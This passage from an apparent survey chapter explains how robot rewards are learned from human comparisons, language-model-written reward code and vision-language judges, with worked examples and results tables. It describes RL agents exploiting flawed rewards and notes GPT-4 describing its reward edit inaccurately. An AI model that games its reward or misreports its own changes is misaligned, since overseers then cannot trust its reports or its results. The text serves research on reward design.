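A person who picks a clip usually knows why, but a plain comparison doesn't record the reason. In experiments by Torne and colleagues, separate judgements of speed, care and hygiene worked much better than one overall choice. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked for reasons more directly in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, using a mushroom-picking game. Each mushroom had six features, such as colour, smell and weight. Participants chose the better of two mushrooms, then said which had the better colour, smell and so on, and finally described in words which features had mattered.

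The feature answers train the part of the reward that belongs to each feature. If a participant's description mentions only colour and smell, the program assumes that the other four features didn't affect the choice. It can then swap the two mushrooms' weights, for example, and keep the same answer. If all four features differ between the mushrooms, there are $2^4 - 1 = 15$ ways to swap one or more of them, so a single answer produces 15 extra training examples.

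In simulation, the reward model learned from fewer pairs when it had both kinds of extra information, and the advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered. Results from 36 participants showed the same pattern. Each of them answered 30 questions of one type, with 12 people in each group. The table shows how the two richer types compared with plain comparisons on effort:

| Measure | Feature questions | Feature questions and a description |
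|---|---|---|
| Harder to describe preferences | Yes (p = 0.02) | No significant difference (p = 0.43) |
| More frustrating | Yes (p = 0.01) | No significant difference (p = 0.19) |
| Took longer | Yes (p = 0.03) | No significant difference (p = 0.41) |

Peng and colleagues conclude that a description makes feature questions feel more natural. That may be true, but it is odd that only the middle group took significantly longer, since the last group did everything the middle group did and also wrote a description. Differences between the people in such small groups could explain it. The researchers had also told participants exactly how to score a mushroom, so participants didn't have to decide what they liked.

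### What a narrow question leaves out

People don't mention everything that matters to them. Suppose that in clip 1 the table-cleaning arm wipes up to the edge and leaves the glass standing, while in clip 2 it misses the edge and knocks the glass over. An annotator picks clip 1 and explains, "It reached the edge." If the program treats the glass as irrelevant and swaps that feature between the clips, it creates a false training example in which a clean edge with the glass knocked over is preferred to a dirty edge with the glass standing. The annotator would probably disagree, but never sees the invented pair. Peng and colleagues reduce this risk by swapping only values that appear in the original pair, but that doesn't prevent the error here because both outcomes for the glass appear in it.

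Merker and colleagues' explanations carry a similar risk. When the robot asks someone to focus on the distance from a person, it removes every other feature from the formula it uses to interpret the answer. Suppose the arm keeps its distance but tilts the mug in clip 1, and passes closer with the mug upright in clip 2. Someone who follows the instruction picks clip 1, and the robot learns nothing about spilling coffee. But if someone can't ignore the spill and picks clip 2, the robot wrongly infers that people like it to come close.

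Even when people answer exactly as asked, their answers don't determine how much one feature matters relative to another. The robot may learn that distance matters without learning whether a little more distance justifies a spill. In the simulations, the method also limited the overall size of the weights, so as the estimate for the neglected feature grew, the weights of the features that had been taught well had to shrink. Explanations made the standard method level off at a worse reward than it reached without them.

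Some participants noticed the problem. One was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features without help. Overall, participants did not significantly prefer the versions with explanations. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction as the robot resolves each feature, but have not tested when to do so or whether the changes would confuse people. A simpler precaution would be to mix in some comparisons without explanations, so that people can still object to something the robot didn't ask about.

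## Turning a written description into reward code

Asking for a backflip in words takes a few seconds, but the agent still needs a numerical reward at every step. Researchers at OpenAI wrote a backflip reward for Hopper by hand, $r = b\,(1 + 0.3h + 0.1v + 0.05s)$, which shows how hard it is to choose those numbers.

Suppose the robot is spinning backwards at $b = 5$ radians per second, at a height of $h = 1.5$ metres, and drifting backwards at $s = 1$ metre per second. To get $v$, the program multiplies each motor's command by the speed of its joint and adds the three results. If each motor pushes at half strength while its joint turns at 2 radians per second, then $v = 3 \times 0.5 \times 2 = 3$. The reward for this step is $5 \times (1 + 0.45 + 0.3 + 0.05) = 9.0$. The table compares it with three other moments:

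| Moment | $b$ | $h$ | $v$ | $s$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning high in the air | 5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 9.0 |
| The same spin, close to the ground | 5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 7.5 |
| The same high spin with thrashing legs | 5 | 1.5 | 9 | 1 | 12.0 |
| Standing still after a perfect landing | 0 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI did not explain why this flip looked worse than the learned one, but its reward function may be the reason. Thrashing legs raise the reward by a third, a low, clumsy tumble lowers it by only a sixth, and a clean landing adds nothing. A programmer has to anticipate such cases and find variables that measure them.

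### Language models as reward programmers

Since 2023, researchers have used large language models to turn written descriptions into reward code. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) describes an early system called Language to Rewards. One model fills in a template describing the robot's motion, and a second turns this description into calls to a fixed set of reward functions that engineers wrote beforehand.

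The fixed set limits what the system can reward. When Ma and colleagues applied the approach to a humanoid that had to run, the resulting program set only a torso height, a speed and a heading. The humanoid did no better than one trained directly on the benchmark's success measure.

Eureka, their own system, lets the language model write any program it likes. They used GPT-4, and one search works as follows:

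1. GPT-4 receives a sentence describing the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines the robot's observations, such as the positions of its fingertips.
2. It writes 16 reward programs.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a separate policy on each program that runs.
4. A success measure scores the policies.
5. GPT-4 receives the best program and its training statistics, and writes 16 revised programs.

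The search repeats this cycle for five rounds. Its aim is to find the program

$$R^* = \arg\max_R F(\mathcal{A}(R))$$

where $\mathcal{A}(R)$ is the policy that results from training on the reward $R$, and $F$ is the success measure. For the humanoid, $F$ is its forward speed. For a pair of robot hands that must turn a cup, it is 1 if they succeed and 0 if they fail. With a measure like the second, the reward program also has to supply the partial credit.

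The training statistics help GPT-4 decide what to change. In one task, a simulated hand throws an object for another to catch. The human-written reward was $e^{-(10d + 0.2\theta)}$, where $d$ is the object's distance from its target position and $\theta$ is its angle from its target orientation. During training, $d$ fell from 0.41 to 0.21, but $\theta$ stayed near 2.2 radians. GPT-4 correctly noted that training was not improving the rotation and proposed making the reward more sensitive to rotation while leaving the distance term unchanged.

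The code it then wrote was equivalent to $e^{-(12.5d + 0.1\theta)}$, which halves the weight on rotation and increases the weight on distance. The success rate still rose from 33% to 64%. Eureka tests every program by training a policy on it, so a wrong explanation does little harm to the search. But the explanations are a poor guide to what the code rewards.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot. Its rewards beat those of the benchmarks' expert designers on 83% of the tasks, even though the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human rewards. But Eureka ran five searches per task, each of which could try 80 programs, and a human designer with 400 attempts might also have improved. Eureka also chose among its programs using the same success measure that was later used to judge the results. When Eureka ran without the statistics on each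 reward term, its average score on one group of nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

Starting from a human-written reward worked better than starting from scratch on every task where the researchers tried it. They suggest that people know which variables matter but are less skilled at combining them. The backflip formula fits this description, since its variables are sensible but its bonus for moving joints is probably too large.

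Teaching a simulated hand to spin a pen required training in stages as well as a good reward. The researchers first trained the hand to turn the pen to random orientations, then trained it further on the sequence of positions that make up a spin. With the same reward but without the first stage, the hand could not complete a single spin.

### Comments instead of a score

Forward speed is an adequate success measure for running fast, but it doesn't capture running naturally. For this goal, Ma and colleagues replaced the statistics with a person's comments. GPT-4 wrote one program at a time, and the person responded after each:

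| Round | The person's complaint | GPT-4's revision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The humanoid does squat jumps | Rewards alternating legs and an upright torso |
| 2 | It walks like a duck, with a low torso | Penalises a low torso and rewards height |
| 3 | It hops on one foot | Penalises unequal use of the legs |
| 4 | The penalty for a low torso has disappeared | Restores the penalty |

GPT-4 revised the code in response to each complaint, but the code often captured the complaint only roughly. For "alternating legs", GPT-4 rewarded the difference between two joint positions at each moment. A robot can keep earning this reward by holding one leg up, without alternating its legs, which may be why the humanoid started hopping on one foot.

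Twenty students then compared the final humanoid with the one trained on Eureka's best reward without comments. A large majority preferred the one trained with comments, although it ran slightly slower. The researchers had kept the comments colloquial to show that writing them required no expertise, but the fourth comment came from someone who had read the code and noticed a missing term.

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) also lets a user watch the trained robot and comment on it. The system works from an expert's summary of the environment, written as Python classes. Its first programs, written without any user comments, worked about as well as expert-written rewards or better on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks.

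Comments helped when the request was ambiguous or the first program did not train well. A four-legged robot told to lie down did so upside down, and one sentence about its torso fixed this. A robot asked to stack one cube on another and let go stacked the cube but held on to it.

The program for this task gave about 3 points per step for holding the cube in place and 5 for a successful release. If the cube fell, the robot got at most 1. A robot that had not yet learned to let go cleanly therefore had a reason to keep holding the cube. When GPT-4 had also seen an expert's reward for a similar task, the success rate rose from zero to nearly 100% after two comments. Without that example, the comments helped less. The researchers wrote the comments themselves, and the second asked for a "denser reward", a phrase most users would not use.

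Text2Reward also produced a backflip reward for Hopper. The researchers watched 100 attempts and judged all of them successful. The code rewards fast rotation of the foot joint in either direction and heavily penalises backward movement, but it does not measure the body's rotation. Reward code is easier to inspect than a neural network, but someone who read this program before training would probably not have predicted a backflip.

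### Rewarding the measurable part of a request

A request usually combines something easy to measure with something that is not. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia et al., 2026) gives the example of a four-legged robot told to trot forward, which means moving diagonally opposite legs together. Forward speed is a single variable in the simulator, but the trot depends on when each foot touches the ground. If the reward code mainly rewards speed, the robot may pull itself along with its front legs, drag its hind legs, and still get a high reward.

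This example is an illustration rather than a measured result. When Sadikoglu and colleagues tested Eureka on trotting, it scored about 80% on their measure. On cantering, it scored only 0.8%, even though the instruction described the whole sequence, in which one hind leg lands first, then the other hind leg together with the diagonally opposite foreleg, and finally the remaining foreleg. A precise description therefore does not guarantee that the code will reward everything in it.

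*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of failure in a humanoid. The instruction was to walk up to a package, stand behind it, and push it to a target while staying in contact with it. With Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw the package. The benchmark counts any package that reaches the target as a success, so neither the success rate nor the training statistics would show that the humanoid had ignored most of the instruction.

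Some requests also depend on what the robot has just done. For example, the owner of the table-cleaning arm may want it to rinse the cloth after wiping up raw egg but not after crumbs. If the cloth looks the same in both cases, a reward based only on the current observation and action cannot distinguish them. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) therefore have a language model write two rewards. One scores the choice of the next subtask and can depend on the previous one, while the other scores how the robot carries out the current subtask. Their agents followed instructions better than agents trained with a single reward, but the method assumes that rewards for finishing the task and each subtask already exist.

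### Watching the trained robot

Two systems from 2026 try to close this gap by having a vision-language model watch the trained robot and report what it does wrong. A language model then revises the code based on these reports.

Reward Design Agent, a system by Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, first divides the instruction into about five to ten subtasks and writes a reward term for each. After training, GPT-5 uses images from several attempts and the reward values to score each subtask as a success, partial success or failure, with an explanation. The system keeps the reward code with the best average score, rewrites any subtask whose wording was too loose, and then revises the code.

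In one round of the package task, the humanoid leaned its torso against the box instead of using its hands. GPT-5 noticed this and gave the subtask "place both hands on the rear face of the box" a score of 0.5. The revised code multiplies the reward for moving the box forward by the smaller of the two hands' contact values:

$$r_{\text{forward}} = r_{\text{box}} \times \min(c_{\text{left}}, c_{\text{right}})$$

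If the left hand's contact value is 0.9 and the right hand's is 0, their average is 0.45 but the smaller value is 0. Because the reward now uses the smaller value, the humanoid earns nothing for moving the box unless both hands touch it.

The robot delivered the package reliably within the first two rounds, but the later rounds still changed how it did so. Its alignment score, which measures how well the behaviour follows the instruction on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.30 to 0.68. Eureka scored 0.28 on the same task. The table gives averages for the two benchmarks:

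| Reward | Alignment, 12 tabletop tasks | Success, 12 tabletop tasks | Alignment, 4 humanoid tasks | Success, 4 humanoid tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.68 | 74% | 0.25 | 8% |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 87% | 0.47 | Slightly above 42% |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 90% | 0.70 | 42% |

The extra feedback mattered most on the humanoid tasks, which are longer and leave more room for a wrong method to reach the right result. In a separate test on two tasks, adding the visual analysis raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82, while dividing the task into subtasks raised it only to 0.84. However, GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, assigned the alignment scores, and it may miss the same flaws that GPT-5 misses during the search.

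Eureka keeps only the latest program and its statistics in the language model's context, so it can easily lose a useful idea from an earlier round. ROOT instead stores every program in a tree, together with its policy, statistics, video observations and a note on what the attempt showed. One language model proposes a change, a second criticises the proposal and a third decides which earlier program to revise and how. If a revision makes the gait worse, ROOT can go back to an earlier version.

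Sadikoglu and colleagues compared ROOT with five other methods, all using the same language model. One of them, LAPP, trains a reward model on a language model's comparisons instead of writing code, and the researchers tested it without the handwritten reward it normally also uses. The table shows how accurately robots performed five gaits, as a percentage calculated from the simulator's data:

| Requested gait | Eureka | Text2Reward | Language to Rewards | LAPP | ROOT |
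|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 79.6 | 78.1 | 9.8 | 0.0 | 86.8 |
| Pace | 74.9 | 77.5 | 13.7 | 7.5 | 78.4 |
| Canter | 0.8 | 67.8 | 1.4 | 70.8 | 70.5 |
| Crab crawl | 1.8 | 65.2 | 32.3 | 31.2 | 47.7 |
| Spider creep | 1.0 | 15.9 | 35.0 | 54.4 | 35.5 |

The percentages measure different things for different gaits. The canter percentage is the share of strides with the right sequence of footfalls, reduced if the robot falls. The trot and pace percentages are each the product of four scores, for staying up, keeping to the commanded speed, coordinating the feet and moving smoothly. A robot that scores 0.95 on all four gets only 81%, so Eureka's trot was already quite good.

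ROOT's main advantage is consistency, since every other method in the table scored below 20% on at least one gait. The large gap on the canter reflects a weakness in Eureka more than in older methods generally. Text2Reward, also from 2023, came within three points of ROOT on that gait and was well ahead on the crab crawl.

Each result also comes from a single policy. The researchers repeated the evaluation three times but not the search, and another search could give a quite different result. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) found that the average candidate reward fails and that finding a good one takes several runs.

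Memory seems to account for much of ROOT's performance. Without it, accuracy on the canter fell from 70.5% to 19.6%, and removing video feedback as well lowered it to 1.4%. Sadikoglu and colleagues did not test a version with memory but no video feedback, so it is unclear how much video feedback contributes to the full system.

People also compared videos of ROOT's robots with videos from the other methods. Excluding ties, they preferred ROOT's version in 51% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the gait. These percentages combine all the competing methods, including some that almost completely failed, so they do not show whether people preferred ROOT's crab crawl to Text2Reward's.

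The remaining evidence comes from three video models, none of which had given feedback during the search. They rated posture and coordination from 1 to 5, and ROOT averaged 4.14 across seven tasks, compared with 3.56 for the best alternative. They also gave LAPP's trot 3.94, although its measured accuracy was 0.0%. Sadikoglu and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings cannot show whether the legs are coordinated correctly. A user who cares about the gait should check the footfalls as well as the video.

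### What a plain description does not supply

All these systems need more than a written description, because the reward code has to read the state of the world. In a simulator, it can look up the exact position of every object and the force on every foot, but these readings aren't available in a real kitchen. Ma and colleagues suggest adding sensors, or training in simulation and then transferring the policy to a real robot. This can work well. For example, a policy trained with ROOT's reward kept its diagonal trot on a physical four-legged robot without further training. But transfer helps less when the important property is hard to simulate, such as whether a cloth leaves streaks.

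The search also replaces human time with computation. On the humanoid tasks, Reward Design Agent trains 40 policies, eight in each of five rounds, for 10 million steps each. Trying one reward program per round instead of eight saves computation, but on two tasks it lowered the success rate from 100% to 20%. Each Eureka search took less than a day on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors. Such a search is practical in a fast simulator but not on a physical arm.

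A success measure is the hardest of these requirements to meet, because many people use a written description when they have no formula for what they want. Eureka needs a success measure unless a person comments on every round. Reward Design Agent selects programs by their visual scores, but it also gives the language model the benchmark's definition of success and prompts it to include a large reward for meeting that definition.

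Cardenoso and Caarls try to remove the need for a user-supplied success measure with LEARN-Opt, which uses language models to derive the measure from the written description. It performed as well as Eureka or better. However, the same misunderstanding can affect both the reward and the measure. If the models interpret "trot forward" as "move forward quickly", they may reward a robot for dragging its hind legs and then rate the result highly.

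## Letting a pretrained model judge behaviour against a description

Generated reward code needs exact readings that a real kitchen lacks, but a vision-language model can score camera images directly against a written description, so the person only has to supply a sentence. Researchers first used the similarity between an image and the sentence as the reward. Later they asked models to compare images, and more recently they have trained models to estimate how much of a task a robot has completed.

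### Similarity between an image and a sentence

CLIP, a vision-language model from 2021, contains two neural networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the other turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length. CLIP's training on captioned images makes the embeddings of a matching pair point in similar directions. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used the cosine of the angle between them as a reward. If $u$ is the embedding of the sentence and $v$ is the embedding of an image of state $s$, the reward is

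$$R(s) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity equals 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Nobody has to label any behaviour or train a reward model.

Much of an image has nothing to do with the task, so the researchers added an optional second sentence that describes the scene without the goal. For "a humanoid robot kneeling", this baseline was "a humanoid robot". Let $g$, $b$ and $v$ be the embeddings of the goal, the baseline and the image, each scaled to length 1. The modified reward is

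$$R(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert \alpha \, \mathrm{proj}_L v + (1-\alpha)\, v - g \rVert^2$$

Here $L$ is the line through $b$ and $g$, and $\mathrm{proj}_L v$ is the point on that line closest to $v$. With $\alpha = 0$, the formula gives the plain cosine. With $\alpha = 1$, only the position along the line from "robot" to "robot kneeling" matters, so details such as the colour of the floor should have little effect. Most intermediate values worked better than either extreme, probably because projecting onto the line also removes some relevant details.

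The main experiment trained a simulated humanoid to hold eight poses, with one sentence for each:

| Pose | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Kneeling, lotus position, standing up, arms raised, splits | 100% each |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Standing on one leg, arms crossed | 0% each |

An attempt counted as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half the time. One of the researchers judged the attempts, which might have affected borderline cases but could hardly have turned 0% into 100%. Four of the poses, including kneeling and the splits, required the largest CLIP model then publicly available.

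The picture also has to resemble the photographs that CLIP learned from. In Mountain Car, the agent failed with the game's plain drawing but succeeded after the researchers added realistic textures to the car and the mountain. All the poses that worked are visible in a single image, which isn't enough to judge a task where the order of events matters. For example, an image of a clean table doesn't show whether the arm moved the glass before wiping.

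### Comparisons from a model instead of a person

A similarity score has no natural scale. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey, conclude that such scores often need normalising or a threshold before they can serve as rewards. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, avoided the problem by asking a vision-language model which of two images is better, just as earlier researchers had asked people. Their method repeats four steps:

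1. The agent practises, and a program stores camera images of what it does.
2. The program draws random pairs of images. For each pair, the vision-language model describes how well each image achieves the written goal.
3. A second prompt includes this description and asks for a label, which can be "first", "second" or "no discernible difference". The program discards pairs with the third label.
4. The labels train a reward model through the Bradley–Terry formula, with single images in place of clips, and the program recalculates the rewards for past experience, as in PEBBLE.

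All seven test tasks used the same prompts except for the sentence describing the goal. Three of the tasks were folding a cloth, straightening a rope and carrying a glass of water without spilling any. It is hard to write reward code for these tasks. For the cloth, for example, a program would have to track many points. The method outperformed both rewards based on CLIP-style similarity and a version in which the vision-language model scored each image from 0 to 1. The second result suggests that comparing is easier than rating for models, as it is for people.

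Replacing the human annotator with a pretrained model also changes the kind of errors in the data. A tired annotator's errors are scattered and partly cancel out over many answers. But a pretrained model that misreads a certain camera angle will probably misread it every time, so more queries only make the reward model more confident in the error.

Off-the-shelf models can also be bad at this kind of comparison. *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen3-VL, an open model with 8 billion parameters, could tell which of two frames from recorded task executions showed a task closer to completion. The later frame counted as correct. Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, was 0.257. If there were no ties, about 63% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Special training raised $\tau$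 only to 0.296, or about 65% of pairs. Some answers counted as wrong may be correct, since a later frame doesn't always show more progress.

### Models trained to estimate progress

*RoboReward* and *ROBOMETER*, both from 2026, train models on recordings of many earlier tasks to judge how robots behave. Each model takes a video and an instruction and estimates how far the robot has got with the task.

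Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, score the end of each video on a written scale:

| Score | State at the end of the video |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing relevant to the task has changed |
| 2 | A small change towards the goal, but not enough |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet |
| 4 | Correct apart from one minor requirement |
| 5 | Every requirement is met |

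Most of their videos came from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations with 22 kinds of robot. Demonstrations teach a model almost nothing about failure, because they all deserve a 5. The researchers therefore turned some successes into failures by changing a video's instruction, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut videos short, so that the robot had only started the task. A vision-language model then checked the new scores against the scale. The researchers added real successes and failures from RoboArena, where people had scored robots' attempts.

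This produced 45,072 training examples. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3-VL to predict the score, and kept the version of each with the lowest mean absolute error on separate validation videos:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat r_i - r_i|$$

Here $r_i$ is the correct score for video $i$ and $\hat r_i$ is the predicted score. On 2,831 test videos with labels that people had checked, the larger model's predictions were off by 0.665 points on average, compared with 0.892 for the same model before fine-tuning and 0.811 for GPT-5, a much larger general model from 2025. Without the artificial failures, the smaller model's error rose from 0.845 to 1.450.

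The researchers then trained a real robot arm on two tasks that the reward model had not seen, with a single reward at the end of each attempt:

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general robotics model | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, larger model | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

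Each figure comes from 20 trials. RoboReward and the person differed by five successes on one task and two on the other, which could be chance. RoboReward's lead over the general model is clearer, at eight successes on one task and seven on the other.

### Learning from failures without scores

Robots produce many failed attempts, and few of them have a score for each moment. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, found a way to use them anyway. In a demonstration with $T$ frames, they set the progress at frame $t$ to $t/T$, so the robot is a quarter of the way through at frame 2 of 8. Nobody can say how far along a robot is when it has just dropped the cup for the second time, but a demonstration of the same task is clearly better than that attempt. Robometer learns from both kinds of information by minimising the sum of three losses:

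$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}}$$

The model predicts a probability for each of ten levels of progress, and the reward is the average of the levels weighted by those probabilities. The progress loss is the cross-entropy between this prediction and the label, averaged over frames. The preference loss is the usual cross-entropy loss for comparisons, applied to pairs of videos. The success loss trains the model to recognise the frame in which the robot finishes.

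The training data contain over a million trajectories, including videos of human hands and failed attempts by robots. Some training pairs contain a demonstration and a failed attempt. Others contain videos of two different tasks with the instruction for only one of them, and the video of the wrong task is labelled as zero progress. The researchers also play part of a demonstration backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work. Both videos in a pair have eight frames, so the model cannot use length as a clue.

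Unlike an ordinary reward model trained on comparisons, Robometer predicts preferences through a separate output, so comparisons can improve its progress estimates only through the parts of the network that both outputs share. The benefit was large all the same, as tests with unfamiliar scenes and robots show:

| Training | Rising progress in successful videos (correlation with time) | Ranking of failed, mediocre and successful attempts (Kendall's $\tau$) |
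|---|---|---|
| Progress loss, no failures | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Preference loss added | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Failed attempts added | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The models score almost the same in the first column, so testing them only on successful videos would have missed that the one trained on progress alone was poor at recognising bad attempts. The second column matters more because an agent in training mostly produces bad attempts. The two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47 on the same ranking test.

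With Robometer's rewards, a real robot arm improved from 20% to 85% success on a simple task within 45 minutes, and from 20% to 70% on a two-stage task. The reward model needed no new demonstrations for either task.

Demonstrations were still necessary. People had already recorded hundreds of thousands of them for other tasks, and the arm's policy had also learned from earlier demonstrations before this training began. Models like these spread the effort of collecting demonstrations across many tasks. Someone teaching a common arm to open a drawer may need almost no additional demonstrations, but there may be no suitable recordings for a swarm of robots or a six-legged machine.

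### When time is a poor measure of progress

Robometer labels progress as though demonstrations advance at a steady rate, but real tasks don't. A robot may spend half its time lining up a key and then open the door in a second, and Zhang and colleagues' survey lists such uneven progress among the main unsolved problems. Wu and colleagues also label frames by time, which makes their results hard to interpret. Their fine-tuned model chose the correct one of eleven labels 13.9% of the time, compared with 13.1% before fine-tuning and about 9% for guessing. Rewards from this model still improved robot policies in simulation more than their rewards based on comparisons or completion did.

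Reversed videos have a related weakness, since a cup that flies up from the floor into a gripper does not look like a real mistake. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, instead collected 3,156 recordings of two warehouse tasks and marked the frames in which something went wrong. In their labels, progress falls during an error by

$$\beta = \min\left(\alpha, \frac{v}{L}\right)$$

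per frame, where $\alpha$ is the rate at which it was rising before, $v$ is the progress reached and $L$ is the number of frames in the error. Suppose progress has reached 0.5, rising by 0.01 per frame, when the robot drops a bottle and needs 20 frames to react. The label falls to 0.3 and then climbs towards the end of that stage. This is closer to what happened than a steady rise, though the size of the fall is still a convention. Every recording also ends in success, so the data contain no mistakes from which the robot never recovered.

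### False positive rewards

A reward model gives a false positive when it rewards behaviour that does not do what was asked, and a false negative when it withholds reward from behaviour that does. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* that false positives are common and more harmful than false negatives. They studied agents that follow a list of instructions in three games where the built-in reward is rare: Montezuma's Revenge, a two-dimensional survival game called Crafter, and Minigrid, in which the agent must touch objects in a given order. A version of CLIP, fine-tuned on expert play, compared the agent's behaviour with the current instruction.

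The researchers first took correct pairs of behaviour and instruction and spoiled them. The examples in this table use the cleaning arm:

| Change | Instruction | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | "Wipe the table" | The film of wiping runs backwards, and the crumbs return |
| Negated | "Do not wipe the table" | The arm wipes the table |
| Reordered | "Move the glass, then wipe the table" | The arm wipes first and moves the glass afterwards |
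| Truncated | "Move the glass, then wipe the table" | The arm moves the glass and stops |

All four kinds of spoiled pair received high similarity scores, even though the fine-tuning had included similar pairs as examples to reject. An embedding compresses a whole film or sentence into one list of numbers. It records that a table, a glass and wiping are present, but retains little about order or the word "not".

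In training, agents collected these rewards across large parts of the games. In Montezuma's Revenge they earned reward even for falling off cliffs. The next table shows the effect on the agents' scores, which combine success rates over all the instructions, for the reward model that looks only at the latest frame. The last three rows show the researchers' remedy.

| Reward, in addition to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
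|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity and exploration bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Binary reward | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Binary reward, reduced if frequent | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| The same, with exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

The exploration bonus rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations and contains no information about the instructions. Agents with similarity rewards did worse than agents with this bonus in all three games, and worse than agents with no extra reward. Adding similarity rewards to the bonus cut the score in Minigrid by more than two thirds.

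Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. In Crafter, about 98% of the rewards the model gave on held-out expert data were correct. But during training the agent did things that no expert had done, and the model was much less reliable at judging them. Agents can exploit rewards learned from human comparisons in the same way.

### Why a false reward does more harm than a missing one

If a reward is missing, the agent has less guidance but can still find the goal by exploring. A false reward, however, draws the agent back to the place where it received it, where it collects more false reward and has less time to find anything better.

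Huang and colleagues tested this in Montezuma's Revenge with artificial reward models that read the agent's true position. All agents in the table except the first also had an exploration bonus.

| Extra reward | Area under the learning curve | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no exploration bonus | Every run failed | 0% |
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Correct reward for each instruction | 0.608 | 100% |
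| Small rewards for getting near the right places | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Rewards for instructions in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

The second row is effectively a reward model with only false negatives, and it did far better than either model with false positives. In the last row, agents kept collecting the reward for walking to the door without first getting the key.

The researchers also argue mathematically, treating the extra reward as an estimate $h(s)$ of the reward the agent can still earn from state $s$. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, the true value is $V^*(s) = \gamma^k$, where $k$ is the number of steps left. Suppose $\gamma = 0.95$ and the agent seems to have finished an instruction, leaving 10 steps, so the estimate is $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. If the agent in fact has to redo the instruction and needs 30 steps, the true value is $0.95^{30} \approx 0.21$, and the false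 reward makes the state look almost three times as good as it is.

An earlier theorem limits how much performance such estimates can cost. Leaving out the discounting of later steps, the limit is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best policy}}\Big[\sum_t \big(V^*(s_t) - h(s_t)\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\Big[\sum_t \big(h(s_t) - \tilde V^*(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

$\tilde V^*$ is the best value the agent can achieve once the estimates are part of its reward. Estimates that are too low raise the first term, but at most to the value it has when $h$ is zero everywhere, which is the same as having no help. If $h$ is consistently cautious, the second term is never positive. Estimates that are too high can make the second term positive, with no such limit. This term is an average over the states the agent visits, so it grows as the agent learns to seek out overrated states.

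The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem, which compares worst cases, because a higher limit does not prove that an agent will do worse. But the experiments used games chosen for their difficulty. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this may exaggerate the harm, and that reward for a partly correct attempt sometimes helps an agent explore.

### Stricter rewards

Their remedy is to pay less often. The agent gets a reward of 1, once per instruction, when the similarity passes a threshold, and nothing below it. The researchers set the threshold so that at least 90% of correct examples should pass. A second change reduces rewards that come suspiciously often:

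$$r = \max\big(\mathbf{1}[\text{similarity} \ge \hat q] - p, \; 0\big)$$

The first part is 1 if the similarity reaches the threshold $\hat q$ and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the share of recent steps in which the instruction counted as fulfilled. If "climb the ladder" counted as fulfilled in 40% of recent steps, the agent probably isn't climbing ladders that often, and the reward drops to 0.6.

The binary reward more than doubled the score in Minigrid, and the reduction for frequency raised the score further. But neither version did as well as the exploration bonus alone in any of the three games. The full method helped mainly when added to the bonus in Montezuma's Revenge, where the two together scored 0.267. The reduction hurt in Crafter because a player has to drink water repeatedly to survive.

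Lee and colleagues' results for RoboReward seem to show the opposite. In their simulations, robots learned more slowly from a learned verdict of success or failure than from a learned progress score. Differences in setting may explain this. Their robots started with a policy that could already do part of the task, and received one score at the end of each attempt, so they could not collect small false rewards at every step. Huang and colleagues' agents learned from scratch and could collect such rewards. A graded score therefore seems safer when it is given once per attempt than when it accumulates over many steps.

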